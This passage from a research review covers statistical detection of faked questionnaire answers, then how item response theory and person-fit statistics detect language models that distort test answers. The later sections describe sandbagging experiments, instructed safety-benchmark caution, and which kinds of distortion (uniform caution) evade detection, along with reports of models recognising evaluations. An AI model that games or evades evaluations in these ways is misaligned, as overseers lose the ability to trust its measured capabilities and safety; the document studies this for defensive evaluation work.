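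Brown and Böckenholt then applied their model to 762 applicants for analytical jobs, such as accountant or financial analyst, at an American retail company. The company had kept only the scores on 32 personality scales, so the model classified whole scale scores as real or ideal. It put about half in each group, according to Seitz and Ulitzsch.

Nobody knew which of these scores were faked, but the applicants had also taken ability tests, which are much harder to fake. Skill at evaluating written arguments should correlate with self-rated critical thinking when applicants answer honestly, but not when they describe the ideal applicant. Brown and Böckenholt used several predictions of this kind and report that the results supported their model. This is better evidence than good fit alone, but it concerns averages over many scores and does not show how often the model was right about whether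 an individual score was faked.

Seitz and Ulitzsch combined this approach with the three classes described above, so that each answer can be honest, edited or purely faked. They estimated that 49 percent of the police applicants' answers were honest, 26 percent edited and 25 percent purely faked. The model classified all 31 answers as honest for 614 of the 1,824 applicants, and as purely faked for only 17. The other 1,193, about two thirds, appeared to switch between strategies.

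When the researchers allowed only one strategy per person, 47 percent of the applicants were classified as edited and 4 percent as purely faked. These are percentages of people, so they are not directly comparable with percentages of answers. But in simulations with people who switched strategies, the simpler model made the same kind of error, greatly overestimating the edited class and underestimating the purely faked one. This only partly supports Brown and Böckenholt's suspicion about intermediate classes, because even the model that allowed switching classified a quarter of all answers as edited, a category their model does not have.

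Not everyone seems to switch strategies. In the experiment with 1,070 people, the usual criteria for comparing models did not favor the model that allowed switching. Unlike real applicants, the participants received a single instruction for the whole questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to stick to one strategy.

Mixture models can also help developers design tests that are harder to fake. In a forced-choice test, people see statements in small blocks and rank those in each block by how well they describe them, instead of rating each statement separately. If the statements in a block are equally desirable, a faker has no obvious best ranking. One mixture model treats each ranking as either honest or faked and estimates how often fakers choose each possible order. With three statements, there are six possible orders. If fakers choose all six equally often, the squares of the six proportions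 add up to 0.17. If 80 percent choose the same order and 4 percent choose each of the others, the sum is 0.65. The model uses this sum as the probability that a person with a faking tendency of zero will fake the block. A test developer can replace the blocks with high values. The method requires answers from the same people with and without something at stake, so an employer could not use it to screen new applicants. It also does not correct anyone's scores.

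### Response times as added evidence

A model that classifies single answers has little information about each one. An "agree" may be honest, edited or purely faked, and the person's other answers indicate only which of these the person tends to give. Seitz and Ulitzsch therefore added the time each answer took. Their model includes a typical time for each item in each class and a general speed for each person, and a response time counts as evidence for the class in which that time is most common.

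Adding response times made the model much easier to estimate. In simulated samples of 500 people, estimation succeeded 98 percent of the time with them and 74 percent without. On the police data, estimation failed without them. Response times improved the classification of single answers less, from 58.5 to 63.3 percent correct. Calling every answer honest would have been correct about 49 percent of the time.

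A single response time adds little because times vary much more than the typical difference between honest and faked answers. The researchers measure times on a logarithmic scale, where the police applicants' typical times for honest and purely faked answers differed by 0.19. In a small experiment by the same researchers, times varied with a standard deviation of about 0.45 on this scale, after allowing for slow people and slow items. If the police applicants' times varied as much and both kinds of answer were equally common, the best cut-off on one response time would classify roughly 58 percent of answers correctly. Using the average time of 30 answers of the same kind would raise this to about 88 percent.

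That second figure assumes that the analyst knows how fast the person normally answers. In practice, the model has to estimate that speed from the same questionnaire, and someone who quickly picks the desirable answer every time may look like an honest person who reads fast. A trait shift causes the same kind of problem. Timing should be most useful for people who switch between honest and faked answers, because the model can compare the two.

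The small experiment also tested whether the three strategies take different amounts of time. Each of 72 people answered the items honestly, with some embellishment, and purely for effect, in varying order. Their median times were 3.9 seconds for honest answers, 4.3 for embellished ones and 3.7 for purely faked ones. The police applicants' response times followed the same pattern, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers had built the model on the assumption that editing an answer takes longer than giving it honestly. They had not assumed that purely faked answers would be faster than honest ones, so that result is more informative.

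If both results hold, no single time limit can identify faking, because flagging fast answers would miss the edited ones, which are the slowest, and flagging slow answers would miss the purely faked ones.

### Classes or degrees

The rival view is that people differ in how much they fake rather than in what kind of respondent they are. The multidimensional nominal response model represents this view by applying the edited class's formula to everyone, so each person has a trait level θ and a faking level η, and there are no separate classes. The earlier analysis of the 3,046 bank applicants was based on this model. Because it is a special case of the three-class model, researchers can fit both to the same data and compare them.

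In all three groups of applicants, Seitz and colleagues found that the three-class model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. They also argue that the model without classes has no faking level that stands for "did not fake". Its faking levels follow a normal distribution around zero, and zero means an average amount of faking. The model therefore gives honest applicants a faking score too, and adjusts their trait scores for something they did not do.

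However, the better fit may have other causes. The constants c_k could differ freely between the classes, giving 558 constants instead of 186 for the 31 items with seven answers each. The classes can therefore also capture other differences in how people use a rating scale, such as a preference for extreme answers. None of the models Seitz and colleagues compared on these data included such preferences separately. A non-normal distribution of faking levels could also produce spurious classes.

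The experiment is good evidence that the model responds to faking, but not that fakers are a distinct kind of respondent. The share of people in the two classes involving faking rose from 21 to 60 percent. A preference for extreme answers cannot easily explain this rise, because it should not depend much on the instructions. But faking could be a matter of degree, with everyone faking somewhat more when a job is at stake. More people would then fit the edited class better than the honest one, and the three-class model would show much the same change.

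The think-aloud study is more direct evidence for classes, because some participants never mentioned an ideal applicant and others mentioned nothing else. But people may not say everything they consider, and a later study of the same kind of behaviour distinguished 35 ways of faking, which fits three classes no better than it fits a single scale. Most plausibly, both views are partly right, in that some people do not fake at all and those who do differ in how much. Seitz suggests that one could model this without classes by replacing the normal distribution with one that starts at zero, where zero would mean no faking.

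For an employer, the choice matters less than the dispute suggests, because the two models correct scores about equally well.

### Correcting scores

Seitz also used the experiment with 1,070 people to compare ways of correcting for faking. He estimated everyone's five personality traits from their honest answers, then tried to recover them from the answers they gave as applicants. The table shows the average correlation between the two sets of scores for each of seven methods.

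| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| No correction for faking | .588 |
| Degrees of faking, no classes | .608 |
| Three classes, one per person | .617 |
| Three classes, one per answer, with response times | .589 |
| One general factor that affects every item (bifactor model) | .496 |
| Brown and Böckenholt's model | .395 |
| Adjusting scores for the number of extreme answers | .475 |

The two best methods improved only slightly on uncorrected scores. The others gave no real improvement or made the scores worse. The bifactor model treats whatever all the items have in common as faking. Desirable traits also tend to go together in honest people, so the model removes part of what the test is meant to measure. Adjusting for extreme answers has a similar drawback, because an honest person with a very high trait level also gives many of them.

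Brown and Böckenholt's model came last, but the comparison may not be fair. They had demonstrated it on scale scores, while Seitz applied it to single items, where it classified 71 percent of the answers as faked. Those answers don't count towards the trait scores, so few are left to estimate each trait from. The same problem affects the model with response times, whose trait scores were less reliable than those of the other models. This may hide some of the benefit of removing faked answers.

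The gains might be larger where people fake more. In an earlier simulation that Seitz describes, correcting for degrees of faking helped most when faking was strong and did no harm when nobody faked. The experiment probably involved fairly mild faking, and many of its items had no obviously desirable answer, so there was less faking to correct.

Seitz recommends his model without classes for practical use. Scores from the three-class model are hard to compare between classes, and anyone in the purely faked class has no meaningful trait score, because the model assumes that their traits did not affect their answers. For 500 people and 30 items, the model without classes took about three minutes to estimate on a desktop computer, compared with six hours for the model that assigns each person to a class and twelve hours for the one that assigns each answer to a class. All three models need desirability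 ratings collected for the particular job, because an answer that is desirable for a salesperson may not be desirable for a police officer.

No one yet knows whether corrected scores lead to better hiring. Seitz expects the answer to depend on the job. If the ability to make a good impression helps people sell, removing its influence could make the scores worse at predicting sales. For police work, where integrity matters more, the correction could improve predictions.

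### Accusing a person

A method that improves scores on average may still be far too inaccurate to support accusing someone of faking. The model without classes is the least suitable for this, because a high faking score means only that the person seems to have faked more than others in the sample. Even in a sample of honest people, someone would have the highest score.

Models that classify single answers come closer to supporting an accusation of faking, because they can flag a person's answer to a particular statement. But these classifications are often wrong even in simulations where all the assumptions hold, and Seitz and Ulitzsch advise against relying on them. They suggest looking at general trends for a person or an item instead. A test developer could safely use these trends, for example, to find statements where faking is common and rewrite them.

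The remaining use of the models is to assign each person to a class. Seitz and colleagues suggest telling the employer that an applicant's ordinary test scores are probably not valid if the applicant very probably belongs to the purely faked class. This is more cautious than saying the applicant lied, but the experiment gives reason to doubt even this, because the class was almost as common among people told to be honest. Until a study shows that real fakers fall into this class much more often than honest applicants do, an employer could reasonably respond to this classification by giving the questionnaire less weight and the interview more, but not by rejecting anyone.

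## Whether language models meet the assumptions of these methods

A language model is a different kind of respondent from the people whose answers are used to estimate item parameters. Person-fit statistics and mixture models assume that respondents differ on a shared trait and that item difficulties are the same for all of them, or for everyone in a class. They also assume that respondents are independent draws from a population, and that answers vary by chance as much as the item model predicts. Language models depart from all four assumptions, and each departure affects detection differently.

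### Chatbots judged by human norms

A student who uses a chatbot in an unsupervised exam hands in the chatbot's answers. If chatbots miss different questions than students do, person-fit statistics based on students' answers should flag the chatbot's answers. Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson tested this idea in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (2024). They gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions from five semesters of chemistry exams and used Rasch fit statistics to compare its answers with students' answers. ChatGPT's total scores were similar to students', but in some attempts it got every hard question right and every easier one wrong. Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024) reports an accuracy of almost 100 percent and a false-positive rate of almost zero.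 The result is now mainly of historical interest because the study covered only ChatGPT 3.5, and Inside Higher Ed dates the data collection to fall 2022.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) tested later chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took a 22-item chemistry test 20 times and answered 20 items from a university entrance exam 20 times. They mixed the 20 runs of one chatbot with 380 students and computed four group-based statistics, including Guttman errors and U3. The chatbots had clearly higher values than the students on all four statistics in both tests. They report significance tests but no detection rates. For groups of this size, their results correspond to an AUC of roughly .94 to 1 in chemistry and .79 to .89 on the entrance exam.

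The difference shrank when chatbots supplied 20 of 80 papers instead of 20 of 400, and most of the comparisons were no longer significant. This is probably because all four statistics take the order of item difficulty from the whole group, and chatbots that make up a quarter of the group change that order. The smaller number of students does not explain it, because an AUC of .94 would still be highly significant with 60 students. An exam board could avoid the problem by taking the item difficulties from students who sat the exam under supervision.

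Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for the items responsible. An item shows differential item functioning if members of two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of solving it. They used the same chemistry test, a 40-item version of the entrance exam, and 20 runs each of six chatbots, including newer versions of the earlier three. Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 exam items. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The method then flagged no entrance exam items, and its chemistry flags fell mostly on three items that barely correlated with the rest of the test. Only one of those three was among the ten chemistry items flagged in the comparison with chatbots.

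The table shows four of the flagged chemistry items, with the demands that two chemistry experts identified.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the item demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting pictures of particles in a solution |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing that equal measuring conditions make gas volumes proportional to moles |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
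| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |

Students averaged 71 percent over all 22 items and chatbots averaged 76 percent, so the total scores do not show these reversals. A student who missed items 6 and 15 but solved 16 and 17 would seem to have been careless on the easy items and to have had help with the hard ones.

None of these chatbots was hiding its ability. The researchers had asked for the answers, and the misfit arose because the items that were hard for the chatbots differed from those that were hard for people. Flagging the chatbots correctly identifies a different kind of respondent, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. Human norms are also a poor basis for detecting a language model that does hide its ability, because the model's ordinary answers may already misfit. Even for spotting chatbots, the approach will probably become less useful as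 they improve, because the newer versions scored much higher than the older ones and a chatbot that solves every item shows no misfit.

### One set of item parameters for all models

An evaluator could instead estimate the item parameters from the answers of other language models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They extended the Rasch model by giving each language model and each item a position on a map:

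log-odds of a right answer = θ − b − distance between language model and item

If one order of difficulty held for every language model, the distances would not help to predict answers. In a separate analysis of 100 language models, the distances helped modestly, even after the researchers allowed for how each model performed on each combination of task and correct answer. Including the distances raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual outcome from about 70 percent to about 72 percent.

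Two language models had far more extreme results on a set of 250 yes-or-no problems. BgGPT solved all 122 whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The records contain only whether each answer was right, but BgGPT probably answered "Yes" to every question and Hebrew-Gemma "No".

No single order of difficulty fits both a language model that tends to answer "Yes" and one that tends to answer "No", yet lz might flag neither. If problems whose correct answer is "Yes" and problems whose correct answer is "No" are equally hard for language models in general, lz is the same for every response pattern with a given score. A mixture model could separate the two language models, as Rost's did with simulated groups whose orders of difficulty were reversed. But its classes would reflect which answer the language models tend to give, and neither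 class would be dishonest.

Such preferences also raise doubts about whether there is a shared trait. Luo and colleagues compared a version of Phi with a version of DeepSeek, and their total scores differed by 14 items. One was right and the other wrong on 2,158 items, but two respondents who each have a 56 percent chance of answering any item correctly would disagree on about 49 percent of items by chance. The rankings are better evidence, because when the researchers removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Their trait levels therefore depend heavily on whether a preference for certain answers counts as part of the trait.

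Item parameters can also change when a test is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave translated benchmarks to more than 100 language models and estimated the item parameters separately for each language. They measured agreement between the languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items have the same ranking in every language.

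| | Rasch difficulty | Two-parameter discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, 11 languages | .54 | .19 |
| General knowledge in six subject areas, 7 languages | .51 to .66 | .13 to .32 |

With seven unrelated rankings, W would average about .14, so the lowest discrimination figure indicates no agreement. Estimation error is unlikely to be the main cause, because estimates from two halves of the sample agreed well within each language. These results favour the Rasch model for person fit, because lz weights each answer by a(θ − b), so errors in the discriminations make the weights wrong. Dhar and colleagues also traced the instability to particular items, so an evaluator could keep the items whose difficulty is stable.

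A capable language model may look as if it were failing on purpose when it answers items correctly but the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for items that stronger language models miss more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 items their method ranked most suspicious, 95 percent had a wrong official answer, according to an AI judge that weighed the verdicts of several strong models.

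Land and Bikel included six reward models, which developers train to judge the quality of other models' answers. One of them gave suspicious answers, matching these wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. This resembles the certification exam in which two candidates shared the same wrong answers. Benchmark material may have leaked into the reward model's training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel conclude that it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

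### How many independent respondents there are

Developers often make new language models by training existing ones further, so a sample of models can contain many close relatives. For example, the leaderboard data that Luo and colleagues used include two variants of the same Mistral model that differ mainly in the last stage of training. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below .8. This excludes near copies, but it is hard to tell how much dependence remains, because even unrelated models have correlated patterns when the same items tend to be easy for them.

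Dependence reduces the information in a sample. Suppose 1,000 language models come in families of 20, and success on an item has a correlation of .5 within families. The sample then estimates the item's difficulty about as precisely as

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 95

unrelated models would. The usual standard errors, which treat all 1,000 as independent, would be less than a third of their proper size.

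In a mixture model, a family of related language models can also form its own class. In the earlier ten-item example, ten similar people could raise the log-likelihood by only 46, short of the 62 required to justify a second class. Twenty near copies of one language model could raise it by 92. The second class might then reflect a shared ancestor, and an evaluator who expected sandbagging could easily mistake it for that.

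Pooling older and newer language models can also produce false classes. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, the chatbots' scores had two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer. The mixture Rasch model always produced false classes from distributions of this shape in Sen's simulations.

Repeated runs of one language model are even less independent of one another than relatives are. Strugatski and Alexandron obtained probabilities as low as 10⁻¹³ by treating 20 runs of a chatbot as 20 respondents. These figures are strong evidence that the three chatbots they studied answer differently from students, but much weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because the sample was so small and the three also differed from one another.

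It is also unclear what population a sample of language models represents. A survey can draw people at random from a defined population, such as the adults of a country, but a leaderboard contains whatever models developers have released and someone has tested. An item's difficulty may therefore change when developers release the next generation of models.

### Answers that are too regular

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so their answers can vary, but they may vary less than an item response model predicts. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, tested this with 14 questions about digital skills, such as whether the respondent can send files from a computer. They estimated the item parameters from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults, then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from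 OpenAI, answer as 1,300 invented people with matching ages, education, regions and sexes.

When infit was computed for each item across respondents, the language model's values were between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items, while the human values for all 14 ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. In simulated answers that followed the human item model, no item's infit fell below 0.70. The language model saw each question in a separate request, so it could not have produced the regularity that these low values indicate by making its answers consistent with earlier ones.

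The other two items, about scanning for malware, had infit values of 1.46 and 1.78. The language model treated this task as much harder, relative to the others, than people did, so the high infit reflects a different item difficulty rather than erratic answering.

Song and Hong also had 200 of the invented people answer three times. The variance of the resulting trait estimates was only 38 percent of what the item model predicted for computer skills and 34 percent for mobile devices. Song and Hong suggest that the language model answers almost deterministically once it has a description of the person. Its reasoning before each answer may narrow the range further.

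The six-item test can show why lz, which is designed to detect erratic answers, misses this regularity. Suppose two respondents have a known trait level of 0. One follows the Rasch model with a discrimination of 1. The other answers the same items with a discrimination of 2, and so follows their order of difficulty more closely. The analyst assumes a discrimination of 1 for both. For the second respondent, lz averages 0.7 instead of 0, and its variance is a third of the value expected under the analyst's model. The table shows how often lz flags each respondent.

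| | Person who fits the model | Overly regular respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers normally, cut-off −1.65 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Fails item 1 on purpose, cut-off −1.65 | 40% | 13% |
| Answers normally, cut-off −0.5 | 32% | 6% |
| Fails item 1 on purpose, cut-off −0.5 | 100% | 100% |

With the usual cut-off, the statistic almost never flags the overly regular respondent's normal answers, but it also usually misses a deliberate failure on the easiest item, because the other answers fit well enough to offset it. With a cut-off of −0.5, it catches every such failure and flags only 6 percent of the respondent's normal patterns, though it would flag a third of honest people. Regular answers could therefore make distortion easier to detect, but only if the evaluator has a reliable record of how that language model normally answers.

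Flagging unusually good fit would not solve the problem, because many people's answers to a short test are just as regular. In Song and Hong's data, 43 percent of the language model's response patterns on the computer questions had an infit below 0.70, but so did 38 percent of people's. On the mobile questions the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The difference between the model and people is obvious when 1,300 patterns contribute to each item's infit, but seven answers are too few to identify any one pattern as artificial. Song and Hong caution against using low infit to detect synthetic data. Their study covers one language model playing assigned characters, so other models and settings may produce more variation.

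### Faking good on instruction

Unlike most human fakers, a language model can answer the same questionnaire honestly and dishonestly with no memory of the first attempt. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) used this to measure faking in nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people with known personality profiles, answering once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. "Honest" meant true to the assigned character, so the scores could be compared with what they should have been.

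The language models rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale. They also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, reporting which statement described them better and by how much. The researchers had matched the statements in each pair for desirability, so a faker would gain little by preferring one to the other. For example, they paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", which both had the highest possible desirability rating.

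On the rating scales, the scores of all nine language models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. The effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was mostly above 0.5. With the matched pairs, it was typically 0.5 or lower and often close to zero. Scores from the pairs usually matched the assigned personalities less accurately, but most correlations with them were still at least .50. Part of the loss in accuracy may have come from collecting only half as many answers.

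These effect sizes are not comparable with the shifts of half and one standard deviation among the Army recruits, because they use a different divisor. If honest and faked scores correlate at .80 and have equal spread, an effect of 0.5 on this measure equals a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. Okada and colleagues describe the rating-scale effects as similar in size to those in studies of people told to fake, but warn that differences in method make the comparison uncertain.

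For person-fit statistics, the size of the shift matters less than whether it is even across items. Okada and colleagues describe the change on rating scales as a general move towards desirable answers. If that move was equally strong on every item measuring a trait, it would look like a change in the trait itself, and person-fit statistics could not detect it. Their analysis cannot show whether the move was even, because it used the same item parameters for honest and faked answers. Estimating the parameters separately under the two instructions, as Liu and Zhang did for students when comparing items, would show whether language models inflate their answers to some statements more than others.

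## Tests of response-pattern detection on language models that distort their answers

An evaluator can make a language model distort its answers, then check whether the response pattern reveals the distortion. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with safety benchmarks, which are collections of test prompts with rules for scoring the replies. They instructed language models to be more cautious during a test, then computed lz. They call this behaviour sandbagging, which means that an AI system strategically changes how it behaves under evaluation, most often to hide what it can do. But a language model that refuses more harmful requests in a test than in ordinary use looks safer than it is, which is closer to faking good.

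### Item parameters from 192 language models

Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and a refusal counts as correct. On these five, the trait level is roughly a language model's tendency to refuse, and a "hard" item is a harmful request that most language models comply with.

Rivera and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, but 192 respondents are few for so many items. If every language model above a certain trait level refuses on an item and every one below it complies, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's discrimination grows, so discrimination has no finite estimate. The difficulty estimate can also diverge on an item that nearly every language model passes. The researchers therefore regularised the model with prior distributions that pull extreme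 parameters towards moderate values.

To test this, they split the language models into two random halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated those items in the other. Without the priors, the items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38 percent on HarmBench. With the priors, the items kept 68 and 76 percent. Inflated discriminations would distort the weights in the person-fit statistic lz.

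The choice of item model is less settled. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model had the best BIC on seven. Only on HarmBench did a three-parameter model have the best AIC, perhaps because a lenient automated judge sometimes scores a reply as safe whatever the language model's trait level. Rivera and colleagues tested detection on this benchmark. Leaving the minimum probability of a safe score out of the item model can make respondents at the low end look aberrant, as ignoring guessing does on exams, so false positives may be more common among the least cautious language models.

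### Selective and uniform caution

The detection test used 196 HarmBench items. A system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's request) stated that the language model was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. One version of the prompt was plain, another assigned a persona, and a third offered an incentive. The prompt applied to every item (uniform), only to the harm category in which that language model was weakest (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered).

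Rivera and colleagues flagged any run with an lz of −0.87 or lower, the 10th percentile among 171 language models answering without the prompts. This cutoff sets the false-positive rate in that group at 10 percent. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

| | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
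| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective caution is easy to detect because most answers still reflect the language model's usual trait level. Suppose the item model gives a language model a 30 percent chance of refusing each of 30 requests in one category, and a prompt raises that chance to 95 percent. If the other 166 items resemble those of the six-item test, the extra refusals lower lz by about 2 on average, even after they raise the trait estimate. That would take most language models well below the cut-off. On a shorter test of 100 items, lz still flagged all 11 targeted runs under the plain prompt.

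Uniform caution mostly goes undetected, as the trait-shift argument predicts. The exception is the incentive version, in which 7 of 10 uniform runs were flagged. Perhaps this version increased refusals more on some items than on others, but the cause is hard to identify from so few runs.

### A language model's earlier results as a baseline

Uniform caution shows up instead in the trait estimate itself. It raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. Rivera and colleagues therefore re-estimated each language model's trait level from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate for the same language model. They flagged a run if the change was larger than the smallest difference detectable with 40 items.

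This comparison caught 84 percent of the uniform runs, including all 17 that lz had missed under the plain and persona prompts. Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97 percent of runs, whether the caution was targeted, triggered or uniform.

The tests complement each other because of the size of the shifts. If the new estimate has a standard error of 0.35 and the earlier one is exact, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level flags changes above 0.58. It would detect a shift of 1.69 almost every time but a shift of 0.3 only about one time in five. Using both tests also raises the chance of flagging a language model that does not distort its answers. If the second test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent and its errors are independent of the first test's, the combined rate is 14.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first test alone.

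An employer can rarely get an earlier honest score for an applicant, but an evaluator may have tested the same language model before. Comparing its new answers with the earlier ones assumes that the developer has not changed the model since. Rivera and colleagues found one service whose answers to a truthfulness benchmark differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6 percent of items, against 2.0 percent expected from resampling. Ordinary variation can also be large. On that benchmark, services' answers differed from their earlier ones on a median of 25 percent of items, because small changes in wording can push a reply across the scoring threshold. The median was 2.8 percent on a benchmark with a more stable judge.

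Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes first measuring this variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged language model. The baseline and the later test must also use the same settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed almost no effect until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An unchanged model could therefore appear to have changed if its baseline was recorded with reasoning on and it was later tested with reasoning off.

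Where no baseline exists, other benchmarks may provide a rough substitute. Language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that merely look harmful, so performance on the two kinds of benchmark correlates at about −.7. If trait levels have a standard deviation of 1, a language model that raises its estimated trait level by 1.69 on harmful requests alone moves about 2.4 residual standard deviations away from the usual relationship. Careful training to distinguish the two kinds of request would have the same effect, so such a deviation justifies at most a closer look.

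### How far to trust the detection rates

The samples are small, so the detection rates are uncertain. With 28 of 31 targeted runs flagged, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 74 to 98 percent, and even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of 70 percent. These intervals treat the runs as independent and would be wider if the same few language models supplied the runs under all three versions of the prompt.

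The false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. In a standard normal distribution, 10 percent of values lie below −1.28 and 19 percent below −0.87, so the comparison models fitted the item model better than theory predicts. This agrees with the overly regular answers found elsewhere. Part of the good fit may come from using the same language models both to estimate the item parameters and to set the cut-off. A new language model may therefore fit worse even if it does not distort its answers. An evaluator could check this by leaving some language models out of the estimation and counting how many of them fall below −0.87.

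The cut-off also assumes that the 171 comparison models answered as they normally would. If 17 of them already distorted selectively and had the 17 lowest values, the cut-off would fall near the lowest undistorted value. The test would then catch a new distorter only if it fitted worse than nearly every undistorted model. If all language models become somewhat more cautious in tests, the item parameters absorb the change and person-fit statistics cannot detect it. The assumption is open to doubt for at least two of the 192 models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated, though this does not mean that they answered differently.

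Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 language models with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Even if those rates are right, most flags would be wrong when few of the models distort their answers.

| | 50 distort (5%) | 10 distort (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45 | 9 |
| False flags | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 8% |

About a third of the flags are correct when 5 percent of models distort their answers, and about one in twelve when 1 percent do. A false flag does less harm here than in an exam, because the evaluator can retest the language model without harming a candidate. Rivera and colleagues describe the 10 percent false-positive rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models to re-examine. A flag at that rate would be a poor basis for announcing that a developer's product deceives its evaluators.

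### Language models told to fail

The HarmBench prompts made language models look safer, so tests with them do not show whether person-fit statistics would detect hidden ability. Jon-Paul Cacioli's experiments are closer to that case, but they cover only small language models and do not use the lz statistic.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrowed the logic of the Test of Memory Malingering and looked for scores far below chance. The study instructed three language models to underperform deliberately on multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Each question had ten options, so blind guessing would get 10 percent right. None of the 12 combinations of language model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

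Two of the three, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly did not follow the instruction. They were able to avoid right answers, since their scores fell as low as 2.4 and 3.0 percent when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option. The third, Llama-3-8B, did perform worse, but mainly because it favoured certain letters. A test for below-chance scores misses this pattern, because a model that picks letters without regard to the question scores at about the chance level of 10 percent.

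A better check for this behaviour is the entropy of the answer positions. If p_k is the share of answers that go to letter k, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln 10

The normalised entropy of a language model's answer letters is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), the instruction to underperform lowered Llama's entropy from 0.97 to 0.68 and its score from 38.0 to 21.7 percent. The other two language models again hardly complied, and their entropy stayed above 0.97.

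Llama chose option E for 51 percent of the questions. When Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter stood for different content, the distribution of Llama's choices across letters hardly changed. Llama now got 72 percent of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4 percent when it was at A. The position of the correct answer should have little to do with difficulty, so Llama missed some easy questions and got some hard ones right. A person-fit statistic might detect this pattern too, though the experiment did not test that.

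*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of Llama with six different instructions to answer badly. It compared entropy with a second check, the correlation between an item's difficulty when the model answers honestly and the model's success on it under the instruction. A clearly negative correlation means the model still does worse on harder items, so its answers depend on the content. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

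| Instruction | Right answers | Entropy | Share of most common letter | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38% | 0.97 | 14% | – |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 30% | 0.92 | 23% | −.57 |
| Underperform deliberately | 22% | 0.70 | 50% | −.37 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14% | 0.53 | 53% | −.18 |
| Give wrong answers | 14% | 0.86 | 33% | −.12 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 10% | 0.01 | 99.9% | .07 |
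| Pick the least likely option | 17% | 0.80 | 36% | −.17 |

Cacioli counted the letters as collapsed if the entropy was below 0.90 and one letter had more than 40 percent of the answers. He counted the answers as blind to content if the correlation was within 0.05 of zero. The two checks agreed on only three of the six instructions for each version of Llama. With other thresholds, agreement ranged from 33 to 83 percent.

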